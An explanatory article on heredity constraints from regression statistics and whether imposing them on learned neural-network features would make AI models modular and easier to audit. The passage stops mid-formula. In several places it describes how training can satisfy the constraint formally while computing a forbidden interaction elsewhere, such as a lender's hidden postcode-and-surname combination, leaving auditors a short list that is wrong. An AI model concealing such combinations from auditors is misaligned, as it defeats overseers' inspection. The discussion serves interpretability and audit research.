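# Heredity constraints on how learned features interact, and whether they make AI models modular and auditable

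## What heredity constraints are and why they might help audits

A heredity constraint is a rule for building statistical models. It allows an interaction between two variables, meaning an effect they have only jointly, only if one or both also have an effect alone. Statisticians have used the rule for decades to keep regression models small and readable. Neural networks pose a similar problem on a larger scale. A network computes thousands of intermediate quantities from its inputs, and any of them may combine with any other, so someone inspecting the network has no short list of combinations to check. One proposal is to apply the heredity rule to these quantities, in the hope that the network then divides into parts that an outsider can check one at a time.

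### Main effects and interactions

A medical example from Bien, Taylor and Tibshirani (2013), in *A Lasso for Hierarchical Interactions*, shows why a model may need interactions at all: two symptoms together can make a doctor confident of a diagnosis that either symptom alone would only moderately suggest. Put some invented numbers to it. Half of a clinic's patients have a fever, half have a rash, and having one makes the other neither more nor less likely. A certain disease affects 10% of the patients with neither symptom, 20% of those with just one, and 70% of those with both. Write F = +1 for a patient with a fever and F = −1 for a patient without, and R likewise for the rash. This regression equation then reproduces all four figures:

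risk (%) = 30 + 15F + 15R + 10FR

The 30 is the average over all patients. Patients with a fever average 45% (the mean of 20 and 70) and patients without one average 15%, so fever moves the risk 15 points up or down from 30. This shift is the **main effect** of fever, the part of the output that depends on fever alone, averaged over the other variable. The rash has a main effect of the same size. Adding both main effects to the average gives 60% for a patient with both symptoms, but the true figure is 70%. The missing 10 points are the **interaction**, the part that depends on the two variables jointly. Fever and rash are the **parents** of this interaction.

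If F and R took the values 0 and 1 instead, the same percentages would give 10 + 10F + 10R + 40FR. The coefficient of F would then be the effect of a fever among patients without a rash, whereas the main effect averages over patients with and without a rash.

### Strong and weak heredity

An automatic procedure for choosing the terms of a regression may keep the interaction of A and B while dropping both A and B. Chipman (1994), in *Bayesian Variable Selection with Related Predictors*, wanted to build the common objection to such models into the procedure as a rule, and named two versions of it. **Strong heredity** allows an interaction only if both of its parents, here A and B, have main effects. **Weak heredity** requires only one parent to have a main effect. Bien and colleagues call the rule hierarchy, and it is also called marginality. Three versions of the clinic example show the difference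 between strong and weak heredity.

| Risk (%) | Neither symptom | Rash only | Fever only | Both | Heredity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 + 15F + 15R + 10FR | 10 | 20 | 20 | 70 | satisfies strong and weak |
| 30 + 15F + 10FR | 25 | 5 | 35 | 55 | satisfies weak only |
| 30 + 10FR | 40 | 20 | 20 | 40 | violates both |

In the middle row, a rash adds 20 percentage points to the risk of a patient with a fever and subtracts 20 from the risk of a patient without one, so its average effect is zero. In the last row, risk depends only on whether the two symptoms match. A procedure that looks for main effects first, and then considers only interactions among the ones it found, would find nothing in the last row and predict a 30% risk for everyone. Statisticians accept the possibility of missing such interactions partly because they expect large interactions to come with large main effects.

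### Functional ANOVA

A neural network computes something much less tidy than a regression equation, but the same bookkeeping still works. The **functional ANOVA** (short for analysis of variance) splits a function of several variables into a constant, one main effect per variable, one interaction per pair, and so on up to the term that involves all of them:

f(x₁, …, x_d) = f₀ + Σᵢ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σᵢ<ⱼ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ) + … + f₁…d(x₁, …, x_d)

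In the first version of the clinic, f₀ is 30, the two main effects are 15F and 15R, and the interaction is 10FR. Because the symptoms are independent, the variances of these pieces add up to 225 + 225 + 100 = 550. The interaction accounts for 100 of the 550, or 18% of the variation in risk.

Splitting a model into main effects and interactions is harder when its input variables depend on one another. To keep the split meaningful, Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Functional ANOVA*, require each term to contain only what no function of fewer of its variables could explain. For continuous variables within fixed limits, the split is then unique as long as no combination of values is vanishingly rare. Strong correlation still causes problems in practice, as Hu, Nair and colleagues (2023) show in *Interpretable Machine Learning based on Functional ANOVA Framework* with the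 example x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂. If x₁ and x₂ nearly always move together, their product looks much like the square of either one, and main effects fitted first will absorb part of the interaction. Whether a variable has a main effect therefore depends on both the model and the data, and a heredity rule depends on which variables have main effects.

### Learned features

Fever and rash are **named inputs** because their meaning was set before any model was fitted. Researchers have already applied heredity constraints to neural networks that work on named inputs. GAMI-Net, which Hu and colleagues describe, trains a small subnetwork for each input, prunes the trivial ones, and then considers only pairs that include at least one surviving input. This is a hard constraint, since a forbidden pair has no subnetwork to compute it. A soft constraint would allow the pair but add a penalty for it to the training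 loss, the quantity that training reduces.

A **learned feature** is a quantity that the network learns to compute during training. A single neuron's activation, the number it outputs for a given input, could serve as a feature, but one neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore now look for patterns across many neurons, such as a direction in the space of all activations at a layer. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, define a feature as a geometric structure in that space whose activation both predicts a concept and causally influences how the model expresses it. Researchers often look for such structures with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary of directions. They use the term "feature" loosely, and *Causality is Key for Interpretability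 Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists neurons, directions, dictionary entries and nodes in a circuit among its meanings.

Interactions between learned features can carry meaning of their own. *PolySAE* (Koromilas, Demou and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a "star" feature and a "coffee" feature. A decoder that only adds features cannot distinguish the company Starbucks from a text that happens to mention both a star and coffee, so *PolySAE* adds terms that multiply features. Each feature presumably also matters alone, so their interaction would satisfy even strong heredity.

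Unlike a named input, a learned feature gets its meaning afterwards, from someone's interpretation. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) points out that the same activations can be divided into features in more than one way, and the choice affects how much interaction there is to find. In *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, Ma, Mei and Sala (2026) took the 16 strongest autoencoder features on each prompt, removed them in various combinations, and measured how much of the change in the language model's behavior they could not predict by adding up the features' single effects. For subject-verb agreement in Mistral-7B, the median was about 2%. It rose to about 12% when they rotated the same 16 directions into other coordinates, leaving the model and its activations unchanged. The autoencoder's own features gave the lower figure in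 all 18 comparisons of this kind. This is encouraging for anyone who wants few interactions, but it also means that what a heredity rule permits depends on which features someone has chosen.

Some tasks depend almost entirely on interactions. In *Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave language models prompts in which, for example, an event runs from January 13 to March 13 and the model must name the month that ends an equally long period starting on May 13 (July). They varied the three months independently and applied the functional ANOVA to the activations. Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, relied on the interaction of the first two months around layers 15 to 17 and on the interaction of all three from about layer 18. Keeping only the mean and the three-way term in the later layers, which deletes every main effect, made the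 model more accurate than it was when left untouched. The main effects are dispensable here because knowing any one or two of the months leaves all twelve answers equally likely. Heredity still fails if the gap between the first two months is treated as a single learned feature, because neither the gap alone nor the third month alone narrows down the answer.

### Modules and audits

A **module** is a group of components that interact much more with each other than with the rest of the system, which is essentially the definition Salatiello (2026) gives in *Modularity is the Bedrock of Natural and Artificial Intelligence*. Modules appeal to inspectors because they could divide up the work of inspecting a system. In *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) want to split a network into parts and interpret each in isolation, which they note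 is feasible only if the parts interact very little.

Whether a network has modules depends on what one counts as a component. In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) tested whether disabling one part of a small network would harm one task but spare another, and whether disabling a second part would do the reverse. In one type of network, this separation scored 0.00 when the parts were sets of neurons and 0.37 when they were sets of directions that cut across neurons. An auditor who looked only at neurons would have concluded that this network was not modular.

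*Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) defines an audit as a systematic, independent and evidence-based evaluation, usually against standards set in advance. It uses auditability to cover everything about a system that makes such an evaluation possible, including documents, logs and traceable data, and distinguishes this from explainability, since an opaque system can still be audited. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes a demanding form of audit for frontier AI companies, in which third parties get deep and secure access to non-public information. Heredity could contribute to only one part of an audit, the inspection of the model itself. In that narrower sense, a model is **auditable** if an outsider can list what influences an output, check each item and find faults.

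### The proposal and its arithmetic

The proposal is to treat learned features as the variables of a regression, find those that affect the output on their own, include only the combinations that heredity allows, and give the auditor the resulting list.

Suppose a network has ten learned features, four of which are active, Chipman's word for terms with a sizable effect. (Interpretability researchers also call a feature active when it responds to a particular input, but that isn't the meaning here.) The ten features form 10 × 9 / 2 = 45 pairs. Strong heredity allows only the 4 × 3 / 2 = 6 pairs within the active four. Weak heredity also allows the 24 pairs that combine an active feature with an inactive one, for a total of 30. The strong rule therefore cuts the auditor's list by almost nine tenths, and the weak rule cuts it by a third. The strong rule also leaves the auditor fewer features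 to understand, because its six pairs involve only four features, while the weak rule's 30 pairs involve all ten.

The gap between strong and weak heredity widens as the number of features grows. For m features of which a are active, strong heredity allows a(a − 1)/2 pairs and weak heredity allows ma − a(a + 1)/2, expressions that also appear in Chipman's count of the possible models. Sparse autoencoders commonly have tens of thousands of features. With 10,000 features and 100 active, there are 49,995,000 pairs in all, of which weak heredity allows 994,950 and strong heredity 4,950. A team could work through the list of pairs allowed by strong heredity, but the list for weak heredity is too long for anyone to read.

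A shorter list is useful only if faults cannot hide off it. Suppose a lender's network has one feature that tracks postcodes and another that tracks types of surname. Neither shifts the average credit score, but together they single out an ethnic group whose applications the network marks down. An auditor who checked features one at a time would see nothing wrong. Under either form of heredity this pair could not act at all, as long as the constraint really holds. (Effects in a trained network are seldom exactly zero, so someone also has to choose the threshold below which a feature counts as inactive, and the length of the list depends on that choice.)

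### What the evidence has to settle

Strong heredity does not guarantee that a model will be modular. When four features are active, it allows all six possible pairs among them, so they may still all interact with one another. Only experiments can show whether training under the constraint yields parts that an auditor could study separately.

The constraint can make a model less accurate. The rule that blocks the postcode-and-surname pair would also block the interaction in the last version of the clinic example, where all the signal comes from whether two symptoms match. Without that interaction, a model explains none of the variation. The loss of accuracy in practice depends on how often real problems have this structure.

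Training may find a way around the constraint. It adjusts a network to reduce its error, so if a forbidden combination would help, the network may learn to compute it elsewhere. In the clinic example, an earlier layer could compute M = FR, which is +1 when the symptoms match and −1 when they do not. The risk is then 30 + 10M. Formally, this model has one feature, one main effect and no interactions, so it satisfies strong heredity. If M is still labelled "fever", the auditor gets a short list that is wrong. Researchers call this leakage, meaning that a component carries information beyond its labelled meaning.

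## How regression methods enforce heredity

Statisticians have given three arguments for heredity: the zero point of a variable is usually arbitrary, large interactions tend to accompany large main effects, and a model that reuses its variables needs fewer measurements. These arguments don't all support the same rule, and the methods based on them exclude different models.

### The arbitrary origin

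Nelder (1977), in *A Reformulation of Linear Models*, called the rule marginality. In a two-by-two table of the clinic's four risks, the main effects come from the row and column averages, so the table that describes the interaction already contains them. A model with an interaction and no main effects assumes that these averages happen to be equal, and Nelder considered such models "of no practical interest".

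McCullagh and Nelder later put the point in terms of the origin, in a passage that Bien and colleagues quote. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a crop's yield depends on rainfall R in centimetres and temperature C in degrees Celsius:

yield = 50 + 0.9RC

Neither variable has a term of its own, so the equation violates both forms of heredity. Now convert the temperature to Fahrenheit, T:

yield = 50 − 16R + 0.5RT

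A rainfall term has appeared, and the equation satisfies weak heredity. If D is the rainfall in excess of 10 cm, the equation becomes

yield = −110 − 16D + 5T + 0.5DT

which satisfies strong heredity. All three equations predict the same yield for the same weather. A procedure that may drop single terms can therefore reach different conclusions in different units. Keeping both parents of every interaction prevents this, whereas keeping only one does not, as Chipman points out. *Bayesian Variable Selection on Model Spaces Constrained by Heredity Conditions* (2013) accordingly treats strong heredity as a requirement for any selection that should not depend on how someone coded the variables.

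The choice of origin can make a linear term look unnecessary. Venables (1998), in *Exegeses on Linear Models*, fitted a quadratic curve to the hardness of timber samples as a function of their density. The linear coefficient was 9.43 with a standard error of 14.94, so an automatic procedure could delete the term. Measuring density from its median instead of from zero left the curve unchanged but gave a linear coefficient of 51.99 with a standard error of 2.63. The first coefficient was the slope of the curve at zero density, where the model was never meant to apply because no timber has a density near zero. Nelder (2000), in *Functional marginality and response-surface fitting*, reanalyzed two data sets for which other researchers had chosen models that lacked lower-order terms. Restoring the terms improved the fit in both.

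This argument is a reason to keep main-effect terms in the equation, but it doesn't guarantee that the main effects are large or even exist. In *A Note on High Dimensional Linear Regression with Interactions*, Hao and Zhang (2015) distinguish marginality, which guides the selection of terms, from heredity conditions, which restrict what the true relationship may be. If the truth is Y = 1 + 2X₁X₂, someone who follows marginality still finds it, but also estimates unnecessary coefficients for X₁ and X₂.

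In the clinic where risk depends only on whether the symptoms match, the equation is 40 − 20F − 20R + 40FR, with symptoms coded as 0 and 1. Every term is present, yet neither symptom changes the risk on average. The functional ANOVA defines main effects as averages, which removes the dependence on units and greatly weakens the origin argument. The averages still depend on the population. If 60% of patients had a fever instead of half, having a rash would move the average risk up by 2 points and not having one would move it down by 2, so rash would have a small main effect instead of none.

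### Large effects and fewer measurements

Cox argues, in a passage Bien and colleagues also quote, that large main effects are more likely than small ones to come with appreciable interactions. Unlike the argument about origins, this is an empirical claim. If it is true, analysts with limited data should first look for interactions between features with large main effects. They should not rule out other interactions, because features with small main effects can still interact appreciably.

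Hao and Zhang argue that exceptions to strong heredity are few in a mathematical sense. A model with two variables has three coefficients, two for the main effects and one for the interaction, so it corresponds to a point in three-dimensional space. The exceptions lie on two planes where one of the main effects is exactly zero, and planes have no volume. But models with a large interaction and very small main effects do fill a volume, and they are nearly as hard to find as the exceptions.

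The last argument for heredity is that it can reduce the number of variables someone has to measure before using a model. A model with all the main effects and pairwise interactions of k variables has k(k + 1)/2 coefficients. A model with the same number of coefficients, all for interactions that share no variables, needs k(k + 1) variables. For k = 4, both models have ten coefficients, but the first needs 4 measurements and the second needs 20. Weak heredity falls between them, since a model with one main effect and nine interactions between that variable and others would need 10. Bien and colleagues compared methods on 572 samples of olive oil, using eight fatty acids to predict whether each came from Southern Apulia. At five coefficients, their method with strong heredity used four of the acids on average, and an otherwise similar method without it used six.

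This saving is an average tendency and not a guarantee, because strong heredity also permits a model with a great many main effects.

### Heredity as a prior probability

Chipman avoided an absolute choice between allowed and forbidden models by giving each one a prior probability, the degree of belief in it before seeing the data. An active term has a prior that permits a large coefficient, while the prior for an inactive term concentrates tightly around zero. The probability that the interaction AB is active depends only on its parents:

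- p₀₀ if neither A nor B is active
- p₁₀ if only A is active, and p₀₁ if only B is
- p₁₁ if both are active

Strong heredity sets p₀₀, p₁₀ and p₀₁ to zero, while weak heredity sets only p₀₀ to zero. The prior also treats interactions as independent given the main effects, so once those are known, learning that AB is active doesn't change the probability that AC is active.

Three variables have three possible main effects and three possible pairwise interactions, which gives 2⁶ = 64 models. The number of models heredity allows depends on which main effects are active. If only A is active, strong heredity allows no interactions, while weak heredity allows AB, AC, both or neither, which gives four models.

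| Active main effects | Ways to choose them | Sets of interactions, strong heredity | Sets of interactions, weak heredity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 1 | 8 | 8 |
| **Total models** | | **18** | **45** |

Multiplying each count by the number of ways and adding the results shows that weak heredity keeps 70% of the models and strong heredity keeps 28%. With ten variables, Chipman's formulas give about 5% for weak heredity and 0.1% for strong heredity. That 0.1% is still about 36 trillion models, so a procedure needs an efficient way to search them.

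No amount of data can raise a prior probability of zero. Chipman gives an example from atmospheric science where such a prior would rule out the correct model. Relations of the form Y = A exp(BC) occur there, and taking logarithms yields log Y = log A + BC, which contains the interaction BC without either parent, B or C. He therefore proposed relaxed heredity, which replaces the zeros with a small number ε. If ε is 0.01, evidence that favors the interaction by a factor of 99 raises its probability to one half. Relaxed heredity is the Bayesian counterpart of a soft constraint, and researchers can estimate p₀₀, p₀₁ and p₁₁ from past data sets.

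More recent priors limit how much an interaction can contribute as well as whether it appears. *Proximal R2 Priors for Structured Variance Allocation* (2026) describes a prior that divides the variance a model explains among its terms and caps each interaction's share at the geometric mean of its parents' shares. If the parents account for 40% and 10% of the explained variance, the interaction can account for at most 20%. If either parent's share is zero, the interaction's share must also be zero, which is strong heredity.

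### The hierarchical lasso

The lasso is a form of regression with a penalty proportional to the absolute size of the coefficients, which sets many of them to exactly zero. It can handle interactions if the product of every pair of variables is added as a variable, but this all-pairs lasso does not link a product to its parents, the two variables being multiplied. Bien and colleagues added that link in their hierarchical lasso, which is still a standard point of comparison. *Inherited Local Shrinkage for Adaptive Functional Form Discovery* (2026), for example, names it as one of two main competitors to its own method.

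The variables first get a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Let βⱼ be the coefficient of variable xⱼ, and Θⱼₖ the coefficient of the product xⱼxₖ. The model predicts

ŷ = β₀ + Σⱼ βⱼxⱼ + ½ Σⱼ≠ₖ Θⱼₖxⱼxₖ

where the ½ is there because the sum counts each pair twice. The method looks for the coefficients that minimize

½ Σ(y − ŷ)² + λ Σⱼ |βⱼ| + ½λ Σⱼ≠ₖ |Θⱼₖ|

The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. So far this is the all-pairs lasso. Heredity enters through two conditions, which hold for every variable j:

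Θⱼₖ = Θₖⱼ and Σₖ |Θⱼₖ| ≤ |βⱼ|

The inequality limits the total size of a variable's interactions to the size of its main effect, so a variable without a main effect can have no interactions. Because Θ is symmetric, each interaction counts toward the limits of both its variables. Both must therefore have main effects, which is strong heredity. Bien and colleagues also considered limiting each interaction separately, but found that this could admit too many interactions relative to main effects.

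A budget is stricter than heredity. The clinic equation 30 + 15F + 15R + 10FR meets the budget because its interaction coefficient, 10, is less than the 15 on each main effect. The equation 30 + 5F + 5R + 10FR satisfies strong heredity because it has both main effects, but it exceeds the budget because 10 is greater than 5.

In this form the problem is hard to solve reliably because the allowed region isn't convex, meaning that a straight line between two allowed points can leave it. An interaction of 1 is allowed with a main effect of +1 or −1, but not with a main effect of 0, halfway between them. A solver may then settle on a solution that is only the best in its neighborhood. The remedy is to write each main effect as a difference of two non-negative numbers, βⱼ = βⱼ⁺ − βⱼ⁻, and to relax the budget to

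Σₖ |Θⱼₖ| ≤ βⱼ⁺ + βⱼ⁻

with a penalty on the sum βⱼ⁺ + βⱼ⁻ in place of |βⱼ|. The problem is now convex, and 30 + 5F + 5R + 10FR is allowed again: with β⁺ = 7.5 and β⁻ = 2.5 for each symptom, the main effect is still 5 but the budget is 10. The larger sum adds to the penalty.

Relaxing the budget means that variable j could have a budget but no main effect, if βⱼ⁺ and βⱼ⁻ were equal and positive. Bien and colleagues prove that, for continuous outcomes and with a tiny extra penalty that makes the solution unique, this happens with probability zero. The proof rules out only main effects of exactly zero, so a main effect could still be negligible.

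The weak-heredity version drops the condition Θⱼₖ = Θₖⱼ. The coefficient of the product is then the average of Θⱼₖ and Θₖⱼ, so one parent's budget can cover the whole interaction while the other parent's entry stays at zero.

### What the constraint does to the estimates

The conditions that hold at the minimum show how heredity changes the fit. Write S(c, t) for the operation that moves a number c toward zero by t and stops at zero. The all-pairs lasso applies S with t = λ to every coefficient's raw signal, meaning the association of its variable with whatever the rest of the model leaves unexplained. Under strong heredity, the hierarchical lasso uses

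- t = λ − αⱼ for the main effect of variable j
- t = λ + αⱼ + αₖ for the interaction of j and k

Here αⱼ is zero if variable j's budget constraint is slack and can be positive if it binds. A binding constraint therefore shrinks interactions more and main effects less. Under weak heredity, the interaction's t is λ plus twice the smaller of αⱼ and αₖ.

To apply these formulas to the clinic, suppose the four groups have equally many patients, the squared error is averaged over patients, and λ = 2. Each entry below gives the coefficients of F, R and FR, in percentage points.

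| Unpenalized estimates | All-pairs lasso | Strong hierarchical lasso | Weak hierarchical lasso |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15, 15, 10 | 13, 13, 8 | 13, 13, 8 | 13, 13, 8 |
| 5, 5, 10 | 3, 3, 8 | 4.7, 4.7, 4.7 | 4.7, 4.7, 4.7 |
| 15, 0.2, 10 | 13, 0, 8 | 13, 0.2, 6 | 13.6, 0, 6.8 |
| 0.3, −0.2, 10 | 0, 0, 8 | 0.3, −0.2, 4 | 0.3, −0.2, 4 |

Heredity doesn't change the estimates when the main effects are large, but when they are small, as in the row that starts from 5, 5 and 10, the interaction shrinks and the main effects grow until they are equal. Where only fever has a sizable main effect, the weak version leaves the rash's main effect at zero and limits the interaction by fever's main effect alone. An interaction of 6.8 counts as 13.6 toward that limit, because the interaction is the average of two entries and only one of them is nonzero.

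The bottom row matters most for audits. Here risk depends only on whether the symptoms match, and the 0.3 and −0.2 are sampling error. The all-pairs lasso correctly removes both. The hierarchical lasso brings them back without any shrinkage and keeps the interaction at half its size in the all-pairs fit. Heredity holds, but only because noise is never exactly zero. An equivalent way to write the penalty, also from Bien and colleagues, explains why:

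λ Σⱼ max{|βⱼ|, Σₖ |Θⱼₖ|} + ½λ Σⱼ≠ₖ |Θⱼₖ|

As long as a main effect is smaller than the total size of the variable's interactions, it adds nothing to the penalty, so the data alone determine it. A strong interaction can thus bring its parents into the model. This helps prediction, and in simulations the hierarchical lasso tolerated violations of heredity much better than a stepwise search did. But it also means that the method can't be relied on to exclude hidden combinations. In the lender's model, the interaction between postcode and surname would shrink but remain.

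### Products and overlapping groups

Choi, Li and Zhu had earlier built strong heredity into the formula for the coefficient itself, as Bien and colleagues describe. They write each interaction as a product,

Θⱼₖ = Γⱼₖβⱼβₖ

and penalize the β's and Γ's. If either main effect is zero, so is the interaction, whatever the value of Γⱼₖ. Small parents make an interaction expensive, because Γ has to compensate for them. With main effects of 15 and 15, an interaction of 10 needs a Γ of only 0.04, but with main effects of 0.3 and −0.2 it needs −167. The drawback is that multiplying unknown quantities makes the problem non-convex.

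Another option is to place inequalities on shrinkage factors. *Structured variable selection and estimation* (2010) starts from ordinary regression coefficients and multiplies each by a non-negative factor. For strong heredity, it requires an interaction's factor to be no larger than either parent's. For weak heredity, it limits the interaction's factor to the sum of the parents' factors, because the natural limit, the larger of the two, again gives a non-convex region.

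The glinternet method of Lim and Hastie (2013), in *Learning interactions through hierarchical group-lasso regularization*, works with groups of coefficients. Each variable has a coefficient for its main effect. Each pair of variables also has a group of three coefficients: an extra copy of each parent's main effect, and the interaction. For continuous variables, the penalty on a group is λ times

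√(a₁² + a₂² + a₁₂²)

where a₁ and a₂ are the copies and a₁₂ is the interaction. This kind of penalty sets a whole group to zero or leaves all of it nonzero, so an interaction always arrives with both parents. A variable's final main effect is the sum of its own coefficient and all its copies.

The square root also penalizes an interaction less when either parent has a main effect. Raising a₁₂ from 0 to 3 adds 3 to the root if both copies are zero, but only 1 if one copy is already 4, since √(4² + 3²) = 5. So interactions whose parents have main effects tend to enter the model before those whose parents don't. Lim and Hastie show that the overlapping-group problem is equivalent to an ordinary group lasso with no constraints, which is well studied. Their method also accepts categorical variables with many levels, whereas the hierarchical lasso software of the time took only continuous and two-level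 variables and was limited in practice to fewer than 1,000 of them.

Haris, Witten and Simon (2018), in *Convex Modeling of Interactions with Strong Heredity*, place the hierarchical lasso in a wider family of methods that penalize a variable's main effect and interactions as one set. These methods differ in how they measure the set's size. The hierarchical lasso's measure gives the main effect an outsized influence on whether the whole set goes to zero, while other measures in the family give main effects and interactions equal influence.

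All of these methods mainly handle interactions between pairs of variables. Chipman extended his prior to higher orders by defining a term's parents as the terms one order below it, so under strong heredity a model can include ABC only if it also includes AB, AC and BC. Methods based on constraints and penalties are laborious to extend. *Inherited Local Shrinkage for Adaptive Functional Form Discovery* notes that deeper hierarchies generally require increasingly elaborate constraints, groupings or priors.

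### Search order and the final model

A heredity rule can govern the order in which a procedure examines terms or the set of terms in the model it returns. These come apart in an example by Turlach that Hao and Zhang analyze. The outcome is

Y = (X₁ − 0.5)² + X₂ + X₃ + X₄ + X₅ + noise

with every X spread evenly between 0 and 1. Multiplying out the square gives X₁² − X₁ + 0.25. If X₁² counts as the interaction of X₁ with itself, the true model obeys heredity in these units, because X₁ has a term of its own. A two-stage search nevertheless misses it. The first stage looks only for main effects, and X₁ has no correlation with Y, so the second stage never considers X₁². More data would not help. Hao and Zhang consider the example too special to be representative, since any number other than 0.5 would produce a correlation. A number close to 0.5 would produce only a faint one, though, and the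 search would then need a lot of data to detect it.

Changing the order of the search can greatly improve selection, even when the final model obeys the same rule. Hao and Zhang propose a forward selection that adds one term at a time and makes an interaction available as soon as both its parents are in the model. They compared it with a two-stage search, which chooses main effects before considering interactions, in 100 simulations, each with 1,000 variables and 200 observations. The new procedure recovered exactly the right interactions 90% of the time, compared with 48% for the two-stage search. While the two-stage search is choosing main effects, every real interaction acts as noise and can hide the weaker main effects.

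Some methods search for interactions under one heredity rule and fit a model that satisfies another. With 10,000 variables there are about 50 million pairs, too many for glinternet to fit at once. One of Lim and Hastie's screens takes the 100 variables most strongly associated with what the current model leaves unexplained and pairs each with all 10,000, which gives about a million candidates. A pair passes this screen if either of its variables is among the 100, much as weak heredity requires only one parent, but the fitted model satisfies strong heredity.

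A method can also favor main effects in the search without imposing heredity on the result. *Reluctant Interaction Modeling* (2019) proposes preferring a main effect to an interaction when all else is equal. *Reluctant generalized additive modeling* (2019) explains that, in practice, this means fitting the outcome as well as possible with main effects and then using interactions to fit what remains. Any pair of features may then enter, whether or not their main effects did. In the clinic where only matching symptoms matter, the method could still select the interaction.

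Heredity can instead be imposed after an unrestricted search, by adding the missing parent main effects of each selected interaction. Chipman describes this as a common practice. The resulting model satisfies strong heredity even though the search ruled out no interactions. A lender could fit the interaction of postcode and surname, add the two main effects with coefficients close to zero, and truthfully report that the model satisfies strong heredity. To exclude such an interaction, the rule would have to require main effects of some minimum size.

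## What theory says about applying heredity to learned features

All of the regression methods start with variables that someone has already defined. For example, someone has decided what "fever" means and how to record it before the procedure looks for interactions. In a neural network, training determines what each feature means, how it is encoded, and the layer where two features are first combined. A network can therefore formally satisfy a heredity constraint and still compute much the same function as it would without one.

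### AND, XOR and the meaning of zero

Take two features that are each either present or absent. The function AND outputs 1 if both are present, and XOR outputs 1 if exactly one is. If 0 stands for absent and 1 for present, then

AND = x₁x₂

XOR = x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂

If −1 stands for absent and +1 for present, the same two functions become

AND = (1 + s₁ + s₂ + s₁s₂)/4

XOR = (1 − s₁s₂)/2

By the terms in its equation, AND is a pure interaction in the first coding but satisfies strong heredity in the second, and XOR is the reverse. Ye and Yang (2018), in *High-dimensional Adaptive Minimax Sparse Estimation with Interactions*, accordingly call heredity conditions "meaningless without the specification of the model parametrization".

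*Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) explains that in ordinary least squares, moving the origin changes the main effects but not the interaction coefficient. *Lost in translation* (2018) shows that in penalized regression, coding can change the interaction estimates too, so a soft heredity constraint may give different results for different codings of the same features.

Hao and Zhang propose a definition of importance that doesn't depend on coding. They count a variable as important if it has a main effect or takes part in any interaction. But this makes the parents of an interaction important automatically, so heredity always holds and excludes nothing.

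The averages in the functional ANOVA also do not depend on how the features are coded, and the heredity rule can still exclude some interactions when it uses them. But they do depend on how often the features occur. Suppose each feature is present with probability p, independently of the other. Switching on one feature raises the average output of AND by p, because AND also requires the other feature. It changes the average output of XOR by 1 − 2p. The table gives the interaction's share of the variance in each case.

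| Each feature is present in | AND | XOR |
|---|---|---|
| 50% of cases | 33% | 100% |
| 10% of cases | 82% | 22% |
| 1% of cases | 98% | 2% |

The mean of a rare feature is close to zero, so for rare features the averages nearly agree with the 0/1 coding. Sparse autoencoders are designed to find such features.

The main reason for keeping main-effect terms in a regression was that a variable's origin can be arbitrary, as 0°C is for temperature. This argument mostly fails for sparse features. If zero means that a feature is absent, moving the origin would be artificial, and an equation with x₁x₂ and no main effects is a sensible description of an output that responds only when both features are present. The argument still partly applies to directions in activation space that have no natural zero, and even an autoencoder's zero depends on a cutoff learned in training.

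The remaining claim, that large interactions come with large main effects, is empirical, and a conjunction of rare features is an obvious exception. Suppose that the lender's postcode and surname features each occur in 1% of applications, independently, and that the network deducts 50 points when both occur. The average effect of each feature is then only half a point. A heredity rule that ignored average effects below one point would block this pair, as an auditor would want. It would also block a harmless and useful conjunction, such as "star" and "coffee" for Starbucks, if neither word mattered much alone.

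Features with a mean far from zero cause the opposite problem. Wang, Jiang and Zhu (2019), in *Penalized Interaction Estimation for Ultrahigh Dimensional Quadratic Regression*, give the example

Y = (1 + X₁)(1 + X₂) + noise

where both variables are independent and normally distributed around −1. Multiplied out, the equation contains X₁, X₂ and X₁X₂, so it appears to satisfy strong heredity. Yet neither variable has any correlation with Y, so a search that starts with main effects fails as it did in Turlach's example.

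In the clinic where only matching symptoms matter, a higher share of patients with a fever was enough to give the rash a main effect. If both symptoms became more common, both would have main effects and the interaction would satisfy strong heredity. *The staircase property* (Abbe, Boix-Adsera and colleagues, 2021) uses the same fact for products of many variables. A network could therefore pass a heredity check on its training data and fail it on a different population of users with the same weights.

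### An interaction in one set of features is additive in another

Besides the coding, training can change the features themselves. For any two numbers,

x₁x₂ = ((x₁ + x₂)² − (x₁ − x₂)²)/4

Let the new features be the sum u = x₁ + x₂ and the difference v = x₁ − x₂. The product x₁x₂ then equals u²/4 − v²/4, which has two main effects and no interaction. For instance, x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 5 give u = 8 and v = −2, so u²/4 − v²/4 = (64 − 4)/4 = 15. Conversely, x₁² − x₂² is additive in the original features but equals uv, a pure interaction, in the new ones.

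A network can build the clinic's matching feature, M = FR, in a similar way, because FR = (F + R)²/2 − 1 when F and R take the values −1 and +1. Abbe and colleagues analyze networks whose neurons square a weighted sum of their inputs, and prove that training makes these neurons compute products this way. The more common ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise, can also compute M, because FR = |F + R| − 1 and two ReLU units can compute the absolute value.

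A standard feedforward network computes its output, or the score it converts into a probability, as a weighted sum of the units in its last hidden layer. If an auditor treats those units as the features, the sum contains no interactions between them, however complex the layers below are, so every such network satisfies strong heredity. A network that learns its own features can therefore satisfy the rule without becoming any simpler.

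The limiting case is the Kolmogorov–Arnold theorem, which Kolmogorov proved in 1957 after work with his student Arnold. It applies to any continuous function of n variables that each range over a fixed interval, and it allows the function to be written as

f(x₁, …, xₙ) = Σ_q Φ_q( Σ_p φ_qp(xₚ) )

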